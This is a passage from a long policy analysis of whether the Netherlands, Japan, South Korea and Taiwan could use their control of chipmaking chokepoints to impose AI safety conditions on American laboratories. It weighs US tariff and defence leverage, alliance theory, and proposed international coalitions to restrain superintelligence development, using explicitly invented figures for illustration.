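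These sums are small compared with what the companies are spending. TSMC is investing $265 billion, about 40 times its grant. The threat of tariffs probably does more to attract new factories. In September 2026 Lutnick said companies that produced in the United States would pay no chip duties, while those that did not build there should expect them (The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026)). Producing in the United States also helps companies win customers. UDN reports that a new plant in Texas helped GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of silicon wafers, win its largest contract ever, a ten-year deal with Micron.

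Washington has also started to buy shares. In August 2025 it took a stake of almost 10% in Intel, paid for largely with grants already promised to the company. Lutnick had considered asking other grant recipients for shares, but officials then said they had no plans to seek them from companies that were increasing their American investments. In December 2025 the department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines, in return for shares. If the technology works, it would give ASML another American supplier to depend on, although the stake in xLight gives Washington no vote at ASML.

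The factories matter more than the shares. TSMC's plants in Arizona are subject to American law, so an order from Taipei to stop serving an American customer could conflict with one from Washington. TSMC would also have hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment in the country it was refusing to supply. American plants still cannot replace what the allies make, but each new one gives a supplier another reason to oppose a safety condition proposed by its own government.

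### Why joined threats are more powerful

Each of these measures might be tolerable on its own. *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, explains why a dominant state can demand more by combining them. In Akimitsu's summary of their model, such a state coordinates threats across its economic relationships to extract concessions.

In a simplified version, an ally has several relationships with the United States, such as selling cars to it, buying its chipmaking tools and borrowing from its banks. Let v be what the ally would lose if one of these ended and it had to turn to its best alternative. If Washington can punish a refusal only by ending a single relationship, the ally will accept a demand that costs it c only when

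c ≤ v

If a refusal would end all of them, the ally accepts when

c ≤ v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

In some relationships, the ally has more to lose than Washington needs to threaten to get what it wants there. By linking its threats across relationships, Washington can use the excess to support a demand elsewhere. It needs no new assets to do this, and it doesn't have to carry out the threat if the ally believes it. The economists add that this power can be useful, because a state that can punish cheating in many places makes trade safer for others. But the dominant state also uses its power to shift trade in its own favour, which makes the world economy less productive.

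Suppose, with invented figures, that imposing a safety condition on HBM is worth $8 billion to South Korea after lost sales. In the credibility inequality, V + B − S is then 8, so Seoul should go ahead if R, the cost of retaliation, is less than $8 billion. Washington could raise its general tariff to 25% (costing South Korea $5 billion), refuse licences for Korean factories in China ($4 billion), or withdraw favourable terms for future chip tariffs ($2 billion). Seoul could withstand any one of these, but all three would cost it $11 billion, so it should give way if it faces them together. Washington could use the extra $3 billion of pressure to demand that Seoul promise never to restrict HBM again.

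Greer's November proposal already works somewhat like this. His office complained about South Korean chips but proposed to exempt them and tax other Korean goods instead. It also made the rate depend partly on South Korea's unrelated promise to invest in the United States. The investment agreements with Japan and South Korea let Washington raise tariffs if they fail to provide the money, so an ally that suspended its payments in protest would risk further tariffs.

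The model assumes that the target believes the threats, but making them believable is harder in practice. Several American agencies share these powers, and Congress may decide some matters itself. Amuse on X opposes the MATCH Act for this reason, arguing that it would fix in advance which concessions the president could accept from the Dutch. Carrying out a joined threat would also do more harm to the United States. If Seoul refused to give way, Washington would have to accept the effects of every measure it had announced, including higher prices for American shoppers, or show that it had been bluffing. Reiners warns that heavy pressure on Europe would strengthen anti-American or pro-China politicians. Allies that fear joined threats also have reason to buy less from America.

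Washington has also backed down when the target could hurt it quickly. In autumn 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to companies owned by listed Chinese firms. In the same deal, China suspended new controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers needed within weeks. China could combine threats over rare earths, soybeans and market access. South Korea could combine threats over HBM, shipbuilding and investment, but it would find a dispute harder to endure because its economy is much smaller than China's and it has fewer alternatives to the American market.

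### Whether chip tariffs would rebound on American AI

A tariff on AI chips would raise costs for the laboratories Washington was trying to protect. Under Akimitsu's rule about input costs, a 25% tariff would make a data centre 12.5% more expensive if accelerators made up half its cost and importers passed on the whole duty. A tariff on a minor input such as Japanese photoresist would raise costs much less, but American chipmakers would pay it and the tariff would have little effect on Japan.

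Chip tariffs are also hard to target. Much of SK hynix's HBM goes to Taiwan for packaging, so a duty on Korean chips entering the United States would not apply to most of the memory in dispute. UDN's industry sources describe a similar problem with Taiwan, where chipmakers mainly ship to assemblers and customers further down the chain bear the duty on the finished product. The sources say last year's tariffs had little effect on chipmakers.

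The administration seems to accept this argument. Its 25% chip tariff exempts American data centres, and the November proposals exempt servers, chips and most chipmaking equipment, including ASML's machines. An ally would have good reason to doubt a threat to remove those exemptions in response to a safety condition. The American technology industry would also lobby hard to keep them. Eastland recalls that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a measure giving American buyers first claim on its chips. The industry has less influence now, since Congress is advancing three bills on chips for China that the industry opposes, but those bills would not raise chip prices in the United States.

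The counterargument therefore applies to only a few of the American measures. A higher duty on Korean cars would cost American drivers money but would not raise the price of accelerators. Nor would duties on most Dutch and Japanese exports other than chipmaking equipment and materials. Taiwan is better protected, because chips and other technology products make up over 70% of its exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times. These include servers for AI data centres, so a duty on them would raise AI developers' costs. But a 25% rise in chip prices would do much less damage than losing most new accelerators, so Washington might accept even tariffs that raise those costs if it expected them to end a cutoff quickly.

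## How dependence on American defence limits each ally

Washington could respond to an ally's safety condition by threatening to cut the ally's military protection. Dylan calls this horizontal escalation, because it moves the dispute into another field. Unlike a tariff on chips, such a cut would not raise costs for American AI developers. All four chokepoint holders depend on the United States for defence, though the Netherlands could manage without American protection far better than Taiwan could.

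### American promises and forces

The Netherlands belongs to NATO, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all but decide for themselves what help to send. Japan and South Korea each have a treaty under which the United States would act against an armed attack. Taiwan has had no such treaty since 1980, when the United States ended theirs a year after recognising the government in Beijing. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States supplies Taiwan with weapons for self-defence and maintains the capacity to resist an attack on it, but does not promise to fight. In December 2025 the State Department announced proposed arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion.

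The United States had 22,332 military personnel assigned to South Korea on 30 September 2026, the fewest since the records began in 2008, according to Pentagon data analysed by Hwang (2026) in *Under Trump, US troop assignments rise elsewhere but fall in Korea*. About 6,000 more serve there in rotation. The same data show 56,601 personnel assigned to Japan, according to UA.News' *Number of US military personnel assigned to South Korea falls to 22,332*.

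| Ally | American promise | American forces there | Main threat | Hardest to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Collective defence through NATO | A few hundred | Russia | Satellite intelligence and air defence |
| Japan | Treaty of 1960 | 56,601 | China, North Korea and Russia | Nuclear protection |
| South Korea | Treaty of 1953 | 22,332, plus about 6,000 in rotation | North Korea | Nuclear protection |
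| Taiwan | Arms sales, with no duty to fight | A small number of trainers | China | Advanced weapons and outside help in a war |

Besides the United States, the Netherlands has 30 NATO allies, including two with nuclear weapons, Britain and France. Even so, the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told parliament that Europe still needs the United States for many things (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, 20 January 2026). He said that some 80,000 Americans in Europe contribute to its security, that Dutch forces depend on American satellite information every day, and that Europe has no substitute for American air defence in Ukraine. South Korea has a large army and a strong arms industry, and Japan has a capable navy, but neither has nuclear weapons to deter neighbours that do. Taiwan makes some of its own missiles, but no government other than the American one is likely to risk China's anger by selling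 it advanced weapons in quantity.

This dependence adds a term to R, the cost of retaliation:

q × L

L is what the ally would lose if American protection failed when needed, and q is how much the safety condition raises the chance of that failure. Suppose South Korea puts L at $500 billion, which is low for a war. If the condition raised the chance by two percentage points, it would add $10 billion to R. That is more than the $8 billion the condition was worth to Seoul in the earlier example of joined threats, so this small risk alone would be enough to deter Seoul.

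Washington can raise q without ending an alliance. CBS News' *Trump orders scale-back of military exercises with South Korea* (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 16 August 2026 to cut back joint exercises with South Korea. He complained that the exercises were expensive and hostile to North Korea, and that Seoul had declined to join the American effort to denuclearise Iran. The Pulse of NH's *US-South Korea military drills to end early after Trump order, Seoul says* reported that the exercises ended five days later, six days early. A Pentagon official said the cut would not harm American training objectives.

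Trump gave several reasons, so it is unclear how far he meant to punish Seoul over Iran. But that mix of reasons makes a future threat easier to believe. A president who already considers the exercises a waste of money loses nothing by cancelling them, so his threat to do so would easily pass the test for credibility.

Other American statements have been more reassuring, though less precise than they used to be. The two governments agreed in 2008 to keep 28,500 American troops in South Korea. Their main security document of 2025 left out the usual commitment to the "current" level, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. Army squadron in Korea deactivated last month* (2026). When American forces confirmed in November 2026 that they had inactivated an Apache helicopter squadron, they said this did not change their "mission, posture, or commitment" (The Korea Times' *US military confirms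 inactivation of Apache helicopter squadron in S. Korea* (2026)). Hwang's *US troop rotations amid 'strategic flexibility' push offer Seoul stronger deterrence* (2026) reports that their commander, General Xavier Brunson, argued in early December that capabilities and readiness matter more than troop numbers alone. He may be right about the military balance, but Seoul can check troop numbers more easily than a promise about capabilities.

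### The fear of abandonment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described a dilemma for dependent allies. They fear abandonment, in which the partner fails to help when war comes, and entrapment, in which the partner drags them into a conflict over interests they do not share. Loyal support makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely, and keeping a distance does the reverse.

South Korea has both fears. The Trump administration wants more freedom to use American forces stationed in Korea elsewhere in the region. Seoul worries that Washington would send them to a war over Taiwan and leave South Korea less able to deter North Korea, according to *US troops down in Korea, up in Japan* (Hwang, 2026). If the Americans fought China from Korean bases, China might also attack South Korea.

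*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder 2011, first published in 1984) argues that the dilemma is milder when two superpowers dominate the world. Each superpower then has to defend its allies for its own sake, so they can quarrel with it without much fear of being abandoned. Snyder used this to explain why NATO's members argued so persistently. His account fits a dispute from 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. As in the current dispute over ASML's sales to China, the Europeans were defending their freedom to sell.

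An ally is less able to defy Washington in this way when it doubts that Washington would defend it. Snyder's theory therefore predicts that South Korea and Taiwan will stay close to the United States, even if they dislike how American companies develop AI. A government worried about unsafe American models fears something like entrapment, since it could suffer from decisions it did not make. But if it fears North Korea or China more, it will probably accept the risk from AI.

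An ally that had given up on American protection would have none left to lose, and q would fall to zero. Threats to withdraw protection work best on an ally that still values it but is unsure of it, and a president who carried them out too often would lose his leverage.

### Why friends seldom coerce each other

Snyder explains why an ally hesitates to offend its protector. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, asks when one government will use economic pressure on another, and how much it will win. In his terms, a "sender" tries to influence a "target" by threatening to disrupt trade or aid. Both governments consider how much they would lose in a deadlock and how often they expect to clash in the future.

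| | They expect few future conflicts | They expect many future conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose far more than sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only slightly more | Sender makes no attempt | Minor concessions |

A government that gives in to an adversary bears the immediate cost of the concession and also strengthens the adversary for their next dispute. When the demand comes from a friend, the government worries less about future disputes and mainly compares the immediate costs. In the first inequality, expecting conflict raises C, the target's cost of complying. It also raises V in the second inequality, since a sender gains something from weakening an adversary even if the demand fails. Adversaries therefore threaten each other often but gain few concessions. Friends make threats only when the target would lose much more than the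 sender, and they gain more when they do.

Drezner opens with an example from 1991, when the United States refused to guarantee $10 billion of loans to Israel while it built new settlements in the occupied territories. The dispute helped bring down Yitzhak Shamir's government, and the next government agreed in August 1992 to freeze new settlements. Iraq, by contrast, lost about half its pre-war national product to United Nations sanctions but refused to leave Kuwait.

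Drezner's theory predicts different outcomes for a safety condition depending on who makes the threat. If South Korea restricted memory chip sales, it would harm American AI developers but put its own exports and defence at risk, so it would lose about as much as the United States, or more. Drezner would therefore expect South Korea not to try. If the United States threatened South Korea, South Korea would lose far more, and he would expect it to make a significant concession. This supports Dylan's requirement that a middle power must lose less than the leading power.

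One of his case studies concerns South Korea itself. In the mid-1970s Seoul arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, a material for nuclear weapons, from used reactor fuel. Washington threatened the financing of South Korea's nuclear power stations and warned that the wider security relationship would suffer. Seoul cancelled the purchase in early 1976, even though it considered what it was giving up important to South Korea's survival.

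The book's detailed case studies are a weaker guide to what a small ally could win. According to Drezner's publisher, they cover Russian pressure on former Soviet republics and American pressure over nuclear weapons in Korea. In both, the country applying pressure was much stronger than its target. The cases show that allies make concessions to a dominant partner, but they offer little evidence of whether such a partner would concede anything to the Netherlands or Taiwan.

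Allies' relations with the United States are also changing. If Europeans now expect regular disputes with Washington, they belong in the right-hand column of the table, where governments threaten more readily but gain less. A Dutch safety condition would then be more likely than in 2022, and Washington would be less willing to accept it.

### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

New Zealand offers a rough analogy for an ally that refuses Washington on safety grounds. It had been allied with Australia and the United States since the ANZUS treaty of 1951. In July 1984 it elected a Labour government under David Lange, whose party had promised to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports.

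The American navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so it could not give Lange the assurance he needed. Early in 1985 his government refused a visit by the USS Buchanan, a conventionally powered destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons. The United States soon cancelled joint exercises and stopped sharing most military intelligence with New Zealand. In August 1986 it formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under the treaty. New Zealand put the ban into law the following year and has kept it since.

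The ban worked because New Zealand only had to refuse. Washington could not make it open a harbour, just as it could not make the Dutch government license a machine. The American response was also narrow, with no trade sanctions, although New Zealand sold the United States a lot of meat and dairy produce. But Washington did make an example of a small ally, partly because it feared that Japan and others would copy the ban. The first supplier to impose a safety condition could expect similar treatment, however important it was. It might also face a similar problem with secrecy if it wanted evaluators to examine models that the American armed forces use.

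The analogy fails on the two most important points. First, New Zealand faced no nearby threat, so it could do without the American guarantee for decades. L would be vastly larger for Taiwan or South Korea. Second, New Zealand supplied nothing the United States needed, so the United States could wait indefinitely, losing only some port visits. It could not go long without South Korean memory chips, which gives South Korea more leverage than New Zealand had but also gives the United States more reason to respond harshly. A third difference is that Lange did not ask Americans to change anything outside New Zealand's ports, whereas a safety condition would change how companies work in California.

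### What Washington needs from its allies

The United States also depends on Japan and South Korea. Its forces there defend American interests as well as the host countries, and it would find it hard to fight China from bases thousands of miles away. Its only aircraft carrier based abroad is at Yokosuka, near Tokyo.

Japan benefits most from this. The 1960 treaty lets American forces use Japanese bases to keep the peace throughout the Far East, whereas the Korean alliance has traditionally focused on the peninsula. Park Young-joon, a professor at Korea National Defense University, told Hwang that Japan's interests are close to Washington's and that Tokyo has welcomed larger exercises. The United States has added nearly 4,000 personnel in Japan since December 2024. It has to consult Tokyo before using the bases for combat unrelated to Japan's defence. An American threat to leave Japan would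 be hard to believe, because leaving would weaken the United States against China.

South Korea has less of this protection. Its bases are close to China, but Jo Bee-yun of the Sejong Institute, a South Korean think tank, thinks political constraints make it harder for Washington to use the forces stationed there in a regional war. Congress has offered some reassurance by restricting money for cutting the American force in South Korea below 28,500 troops. But UA.News notes that the restriction applies only under certain conditions and doesn't specify how many of those troops must be permanently assigned. The restriction also didn't stop the president from shortening the exercises.

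Governments that host American bases could threaten to close them, but they would lose protection themselves. Europeans faced the same difficulty in the dispute over Greenland. The Council on Foreign Relations listed limiting American access to bases among Europe's "nuclear options", technically available but extreme. Allies can therefore use the bases more effectively to discourage Washington from leaving than to win changes in an unrelated field such as AI.

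Taiwan hosts no American bases, but many Taiwanese believe that its chip industry serves a similar purpose. In 2021 Tsai Ing-wen, then president, wrote in Foreign Affairs about a "silicon shield" that helps protect the island. The argument is that China might hesitate to start a war that would cut off chips it needs, and that the United States might fight to keep its own supply.

The second part is plausible, but chips are not the only reason for American support. Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during the 1996 crisis, long before TSMC dominated advanced chipmaking. American officials also care about sea routes, about keeping the Chinese navy out of the wider Pacific and about what Japan would conclude if Taiwan fell. Taiwan's chip industry probably strengthens American support, though nobody can measure by how much.

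Withholding chips could weaken the extra reason TSMC gives Washington to defend Taiwan. That reason exists only if chip supply is safer under Taipei than it would be under Beijing. Suppose Washington expected to receive all the chips it needs from a free Taiwan but only 20% if China took over. Defending Taiwan would then preserve 80% of the chips it needs. If Taiwan stopped packaging a third of American accelerators in a dispute over safety, Washington might expect only about 67% from a free Taiwan, so defending it would preserve only about 47%. The dispute would also encourage American chip designers to move orders elsewhere, which would make Taiwan less important even after supplies resumed.

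A condition that laboratories could easily meet would do less damage, because TSMC could keep shipping as many chips as before. Some American officials might welcome the safeguards. But Taiwan would still have shown that it was willing to use chips as leverage against its most important supporter, and Beijing could point to the quarrel to argue that the Americans would not defend the island.

### What Europe did over Greenland

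The January 2026 dispute over Greenland tested whether European governments would use their strongest economic tools when Washington threatened one of them. On 17 January Trump announced 10% tariffs on eight countries that had sent troops to the island, including Denmark and the Netherlands. The tariffs would begin on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June and stay until Denmark sold Greenland (Kohut, Maślanka and Menkiszak, *Trump escalates dispute over Greenland by targeting European allies with tariffs*, 2026).

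The Dutch government tried to ease tensions. Its foreign minister wrote in a letter to parliament that allies should not use trade measures to put pressure on each other (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Raad Algemene Zaken en Raad Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2026). That principle would be awkward for the Dutch government if it later made ASML's exports conditional on American behaviour. EU ambassadors met the same day, and DW (2026) reported suggestions that President Macron of France wanted to prepare the Anti-Coercion Instrument.

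Brekelmans told parliament two days later that every option was open. He discussed three: the instrument, a €93 billion package of countermeasures, and suspending the EU's trade deal with the United States. He did not mention ASML when discussing them. CSIS's *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats to Greenland?* lists export restrictions among the measures the instrument allows, so it could have been used to restrict ASML's sales. Market analysts did suggest taxing exports of the company's machines. Governments may have discussed ASML in private, but the public threats concerned American access to the European market.

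Brekelmans also explained why the Dutch were keeping their threats vague. If Europe announced exactly what it would do after 1 February, Washington might retaliate before then and make a settlement harder. The vagueness was prudent, but it kept B, the penalty for backing down, low. He repeatedly stressed the need to keep the Americans involved in NATO and Ukraine.

Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force and withdrew the tariff threat on 21 January, before Europe had used any of these measures. The Labour and Green MP Kati Piri credited several causes, including firm words from France and Germany, falling share prices, opposition in the American Senate and mediation by NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte (Tweede Kamer's *Buitengewone Europese Raad inzake Amerikaanse importheffingen d.d. 22 januari 2026* (2026)). With so many causes, the episode is only modest evidence that European threats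 can work. In the same debate, a Christian Union MP asked whether Dutch policy did enough to keep other powers dependent on Europe through "control points", and a Socialist MP pointed out that Dutch F-35 fighters depend on the United States.

*Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, by the legal scholar Umair Ghori, argues instead that the Dutch have the most influence when they hint at relaxing their controls on China. But Washington would see such a hint as a security threat from a country that relies on American protection.

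### Which ally is freest to act

If defence were the only consideration, the Netherlands would have the most freedom to impose a safety condition, followed by Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This is almost the reverse of how quickly each could affect American laboratories. By the earlier estimates, a Dutch ban on new machines would take 13 months to affect them, while Taiwan could do so in three.

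Dependence on American defence limits the Netherlands least, because Russia would have to cross or bypass other NATO countries to invade it, and those countries would have their own reasons to fight. Washington could still hurt the Dutch by withholding satellite information or help for Ukraine. But the Dutch could survive a long period of bad relations with Washington, as New Zealand did.

Japan is harder to rank. Washington needs more from it than from the Netherlands, and a Japanese government might use this to resist pressure. Japan still ranks second because its three nuclear-armed neighbours make the American defence guarantee much more valuable to it, and it has no European-style alliance to fall back on.

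South Korea could probably defend itself better against a conventional North Korean attack than Japan could against China. But South Korea cannot replace American nuclear protection without building its own weapons, which Washington has stopped it from doing before. The events of August also showed that an American president can reduce military cooperation within days and regard that as a saving.

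Taiwan has the least freedom. China, which is much larger, claims its territory, and Taiwan relies on the United States for most of its advanced weapons and its best hope of outside help. The United States could punish Taiwan without breaking a treaty. Delaying an arms shipment or making an ambiguous remark about Taiwan's status would be enough to alarm Taipei, and either could encourage Beijing.

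## Whether any coalition could make the conditions credible

A coalition might combine Taiwanese or Korean speed with Dutch freedom of action, and spread American retaliation over more countries. Its threat would be credible only if its members kept withholding supply after Washington offered each of them a reason to stop.

### A treaty for countries that cannot win the race

The most ambitious plan for such a coalition grew out of *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper on how countries would behave if AI advanced quickly and governments failed to coordinate. It argues that access to AI would decide almost everything, and that once AI had automated most AI research, the leader's advantage would keep growing. Middle powers can neither win this race nor stop it alone. The paper predicts that many of them will make a "Vassal's Wager", siding with a superpower and hoping it respects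 their sovereignty after it wins. Forethought's plan to trade chips for access is a version of this wager on better terms.

The wager does not address the danger that the superpower loses control of its own AI. The same researchers therefore designed a treaty through which middle powers would try to stop anyone from building superintelligence, without needing the United States or China to join at the start. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members limit trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

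Penalties would rise if a country pursued more dangerous research outside an agreed verification system. Members would begin with tighter export controls and move on to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would fix the red lines and penalties in advance, so a government thinking of crossing a line would know what to expect. Every member would impose the penalties at the same time, so any retaliation would fall on the whole coalition. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence by arguing that the research was an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

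Acting in unison is the most useful part of the plan, because it addresses the isolation the Dutch faced in 2023. But it would be hard to arrange in Europe, because all 27 EU governments would have to give up in advance their right to veto sanctions.

The self-defence clause would probably do more harm than good. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments that read this broadly usually still require an attack to be close. On any ordinary reading, training a model is neither an armed attack nor a sign that one is close. Japan and South Korea would also be claiming a right to attack the country whose troops help defend them. Washington wouldn't believe the threat, but would have a good reason to punish anyone who signed. The clause would therefore invite harsher retaliation without making Washington think a cutoff any likelier. It is meant as insurance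 in case economic pressure fails, since American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses to reach superintelligence first if they thought it was two to five years away.

### Who would have to sign

The treaty would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Economists call this an assurance contract. Early signatories would have no obligations until enough others had joined, so they would not have to anger Washington while the coalition was too small to matter.

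The table's figures are rounded estimates for 2025. The GDP figures come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the population figures come from the United Nations and the EU. World GDP was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, and world population was about 8.2 billion.

| Group | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany | $13.4 trillion | 11% | 300 million | 3.6% |
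| The whole EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | $28 trillion | 24% | 648 million | 7.9% |
| The second group with India | $32 trillion | 28% | 2.1 billion | 26% |
| The second group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Britain | $36 trillion | 31% | 1.7 billion | 21% |

The four chokepoint holders and Germany would miss both thresholds. With the whole EU, they would pass the GDP threshold, but adjusting for price differences would lower their share to about 20%, too close to the threshold to tell whether they would pass. They would still be a billion people short of the population threshold. India could fill that gap alone, so it could set its own terms for joining. Without India or China, the coalition would need several very large developing countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together would leave it just short, so the table also includes Britain.

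Taiwan's membership would also be difficult because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and several whose populations the treaty needs would hesitate to sign alongside it. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, but China had joined just before and accepted the arrangement.

These thresholds are also a poor measure of power over chips. Taiwan and South Korea have 2.3% of world GDP and 0.9% of its people, yet either could stop production of most new accelerators. Nigeria and Brazil would add over 400 million people to the treaty but could not withhold any important part of an AI chip. Size matters more at the treaty's later stages, when members would close their markets to American AI or impose an embargo. A coalition that wanted only to attach conditions to chip sales could agree to begin once its members controlled,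 for example, 80% of HBM and advanced packaging.

Barnett gives a reason not to wait for a billion more people. He lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and says that a refusal to accept international verification can be reversed, but progress in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. By the time the treaty had enough signatories, its members might still control chips but no longer be able to prevent what they feared.

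### Why MIRI starts with Washington and Beijing

Barnett's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has its own plan for a coalition that would exclude some countries at first but begin with the two strongest, the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that these two lead an Executive Council that could later admit others. The agreement would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The ban would be strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, but people could keep using existing models.

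MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and cloud computing could keep countries outside the agreement from overtaking its members, because it could slow them and would probably detect them. Outsiders would get no new chips, and their old ones would wear out or become obsolete. Members would refuse to buy outsiders' AI services and could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use sabotage. Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and poorer members would get help with the cost of monitoring. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to disable its own large clusters.

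This plan deals with defection better than the middle-power treaty does. One critic of that treaty pointed out that Washington could press member governments one at a time and make leaving early attractive. One of the treaty's designers agreed that the first version had not addressed this. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving and thought the coalition would need governments deeply convinced of the danger.

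MIRI's answers work mainly because the United States and China would be in the coalition. It notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from one or both, so the two powers could persuade those countries to join. In a coalition aimed at American AI developers, the same dependence would help the United States persuade members to leave. The middle powers would also have little computing power to offer new members.

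MIRI's plan names the Netherlands and Taiwan among the countries needed early on. With American support, they would withhold equipment and chips from outsiders, much as the Dutch have kept EUV machines from China. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that even bitter rivals have reason to cooperate against an AI that could destroy them both. The allies cannot count on this reasoning in a dispute with Washington unless American leaders fear AI more than they resent foreign pressure. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

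### Five possible coalitions

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) recommends small groups of countries with complementary strengths. She expects that a superpower would be deterred from coercing them if leverage were spread evenly among the members. Small groups are easier to form than the treaty, but leverage and danger are spread unevenly in the chip industry.

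| Coalition | What it controls | Most exposed member | Who gains by leaving | How Washington could split it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Germany | EUV machines, including their mirrors and lasers | Netherlands | Germany, by protecting its carmakers | Raise duties on German cars until Berlin withdraws |
| Netherlands and Japan | Nearly all advanced lithography, and much of the world's photoresist and wafers | Japan | Japan, whose toolmakers could win Dutch orders for older machines | Exempt Japanese companies from new controls on China |
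| Taiwan and South Korea | About 90% of advanced packaging and 83% of HBM | Taiwan | South Korea, because Samsung also makes and packages chips | Delay arms for Taiwan and offer Seoul lower tariffs |
| All four with the EU | Everything above, and access to a market of 450 million people | Taiwan | EU members with no large chip companies | Offer separate deals on tariffs and defence |
| Any of these with American supporters | The same goods, with help from laboratories or Congress | The same ally as before | A laboratory that rejects the terms and wins favour in Washington | Forbid American companies to accept foreign terms |

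Germany would give the Dutch political support, as it has over the MATCH Act, but little extra leverage. German mirrors and lasers go into ASML's machines, so a joint refusal would still take about 13 months to affect an AI laboratory. Germany's participation would make the refusal harder to reverse, because ASML could not build machines without German parts even if the Dutch government backed down.

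If Japan joined and withheld photoresist, the delay would shorten to about seven months. The Dutch and Japanese have coordinated before, restricting equipment for China in 2023, though Washington organised that effort. Commercial rivalry might work against a coalition. *Beyond ASML* (Yadav and Advani, 2026) proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India build a competitor to ASML. Japan would provide materials, South Korea factories, the Emirates money and India engineers. The paper describes this as a decade-long programme, so it could not help American chipmakers during a dispute. But if the Dutch began withholding machines, Japan and South Korea would have a much stronger reason to fund a competitor to ASML than to join the Dutch.

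Taiwan and South Korea would be the most powerful pair but also the most fragile. Either could cause a shortage within about four months. Joint controls might also give Seoul the multilateral basis it needs to put HBM under export control, although one partner may not be enough. The pair would be fragile because Samsung has spent years trying to win customers from TSMC. If Taiwan refused to supply American chip designers and South Korea did not, Taiwan would lose orders to Samsung while facing the greater military danger.

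The Europeans who defied Reagan over the Soviet pipeline were protecting their sales, but every member of a coalition that withheld chips could earn more by selling them anyway. Such a coalition would last longer if most buyers could easily meet its condition and members sold freely to those that did.

### What the Anti-Coercion Instrument could contribute

Bringing in the whole EU would give the coalition a threat besides withholding chips. The Anti-Coercion Instrument lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts and restrictions on intellectual property. The EU could therefore penalize American technology companies in a market they value without restricting chip sales.

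The EU's process for responding to coercion is slow. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and ministers then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. The EU must also try to negotiate before it retaliates. If each stage took the full time allowed, the Dutch would wait about six months for help, while Washington could begin punishing them within days.

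The decision on coercion requires at least 15 of the 27 members, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, Italy, Poland and any fourth country could block it. Washington could pressure German and Italian exporters through tariffs, and Poland by raising doubts about American troops. It could also argue that the Dutch had started the coercion by making chip supply conditional. The regulation requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, so some members would have a respectable reason to abstain, which in practice counts as a vote against.

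The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would not protect coalition members outside the EU. The EU may coordinate with other countries facing similar pressure, but it has no duty to retaliate if Washington punishes Taiwan. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would need a separate promise from the EU, and none of them could be sure that 15 European governments would keep it.

### The bargain in numbers

The target gives in if its expected loss from being denied supplies, p × D, exceeds its cost of complying, C. The threat is credible if V + B > S + R. A coalition changes both inequalities. All figures below are invented and in billions of dollars.

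| Supplier | V (value of slowing AI) | B (cost of backing down) | S (lost sales) | R (retaliation) | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ally acting alone | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | No, because 7 is less than 25 |
| Each of five allies, sharing the retaliation | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Yes, because 15 is more than 9 |
| One of the five, if it suffers all the retaliation | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | No, because 15 is less than 25 |

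The benefit of slowing AI (V) is higher for the coalition because five allies could slow it by more than one could, and the loss from backing down (B) is higher because a member that did so would also let its partners down. But unless members compensate each other, the coalition is credible only if Washington spreads its retaliation, and Washington would have strong reason to concentrate it on the weakest member. Suppose that is Taiwan, which would then need $10 billion in compensation to stay. The other four would each be $10 billion better off going ahead than backing down, so they could afford to pay $2.5 billion each. If the dispute also raised Taiwan's expected losses from a war by $50 billion, it would need $60 billion, and the other four would be willing to pay at most $40 billion between them. Taiwan might refuse even a larger sum, since money cannot replace American help in a war.

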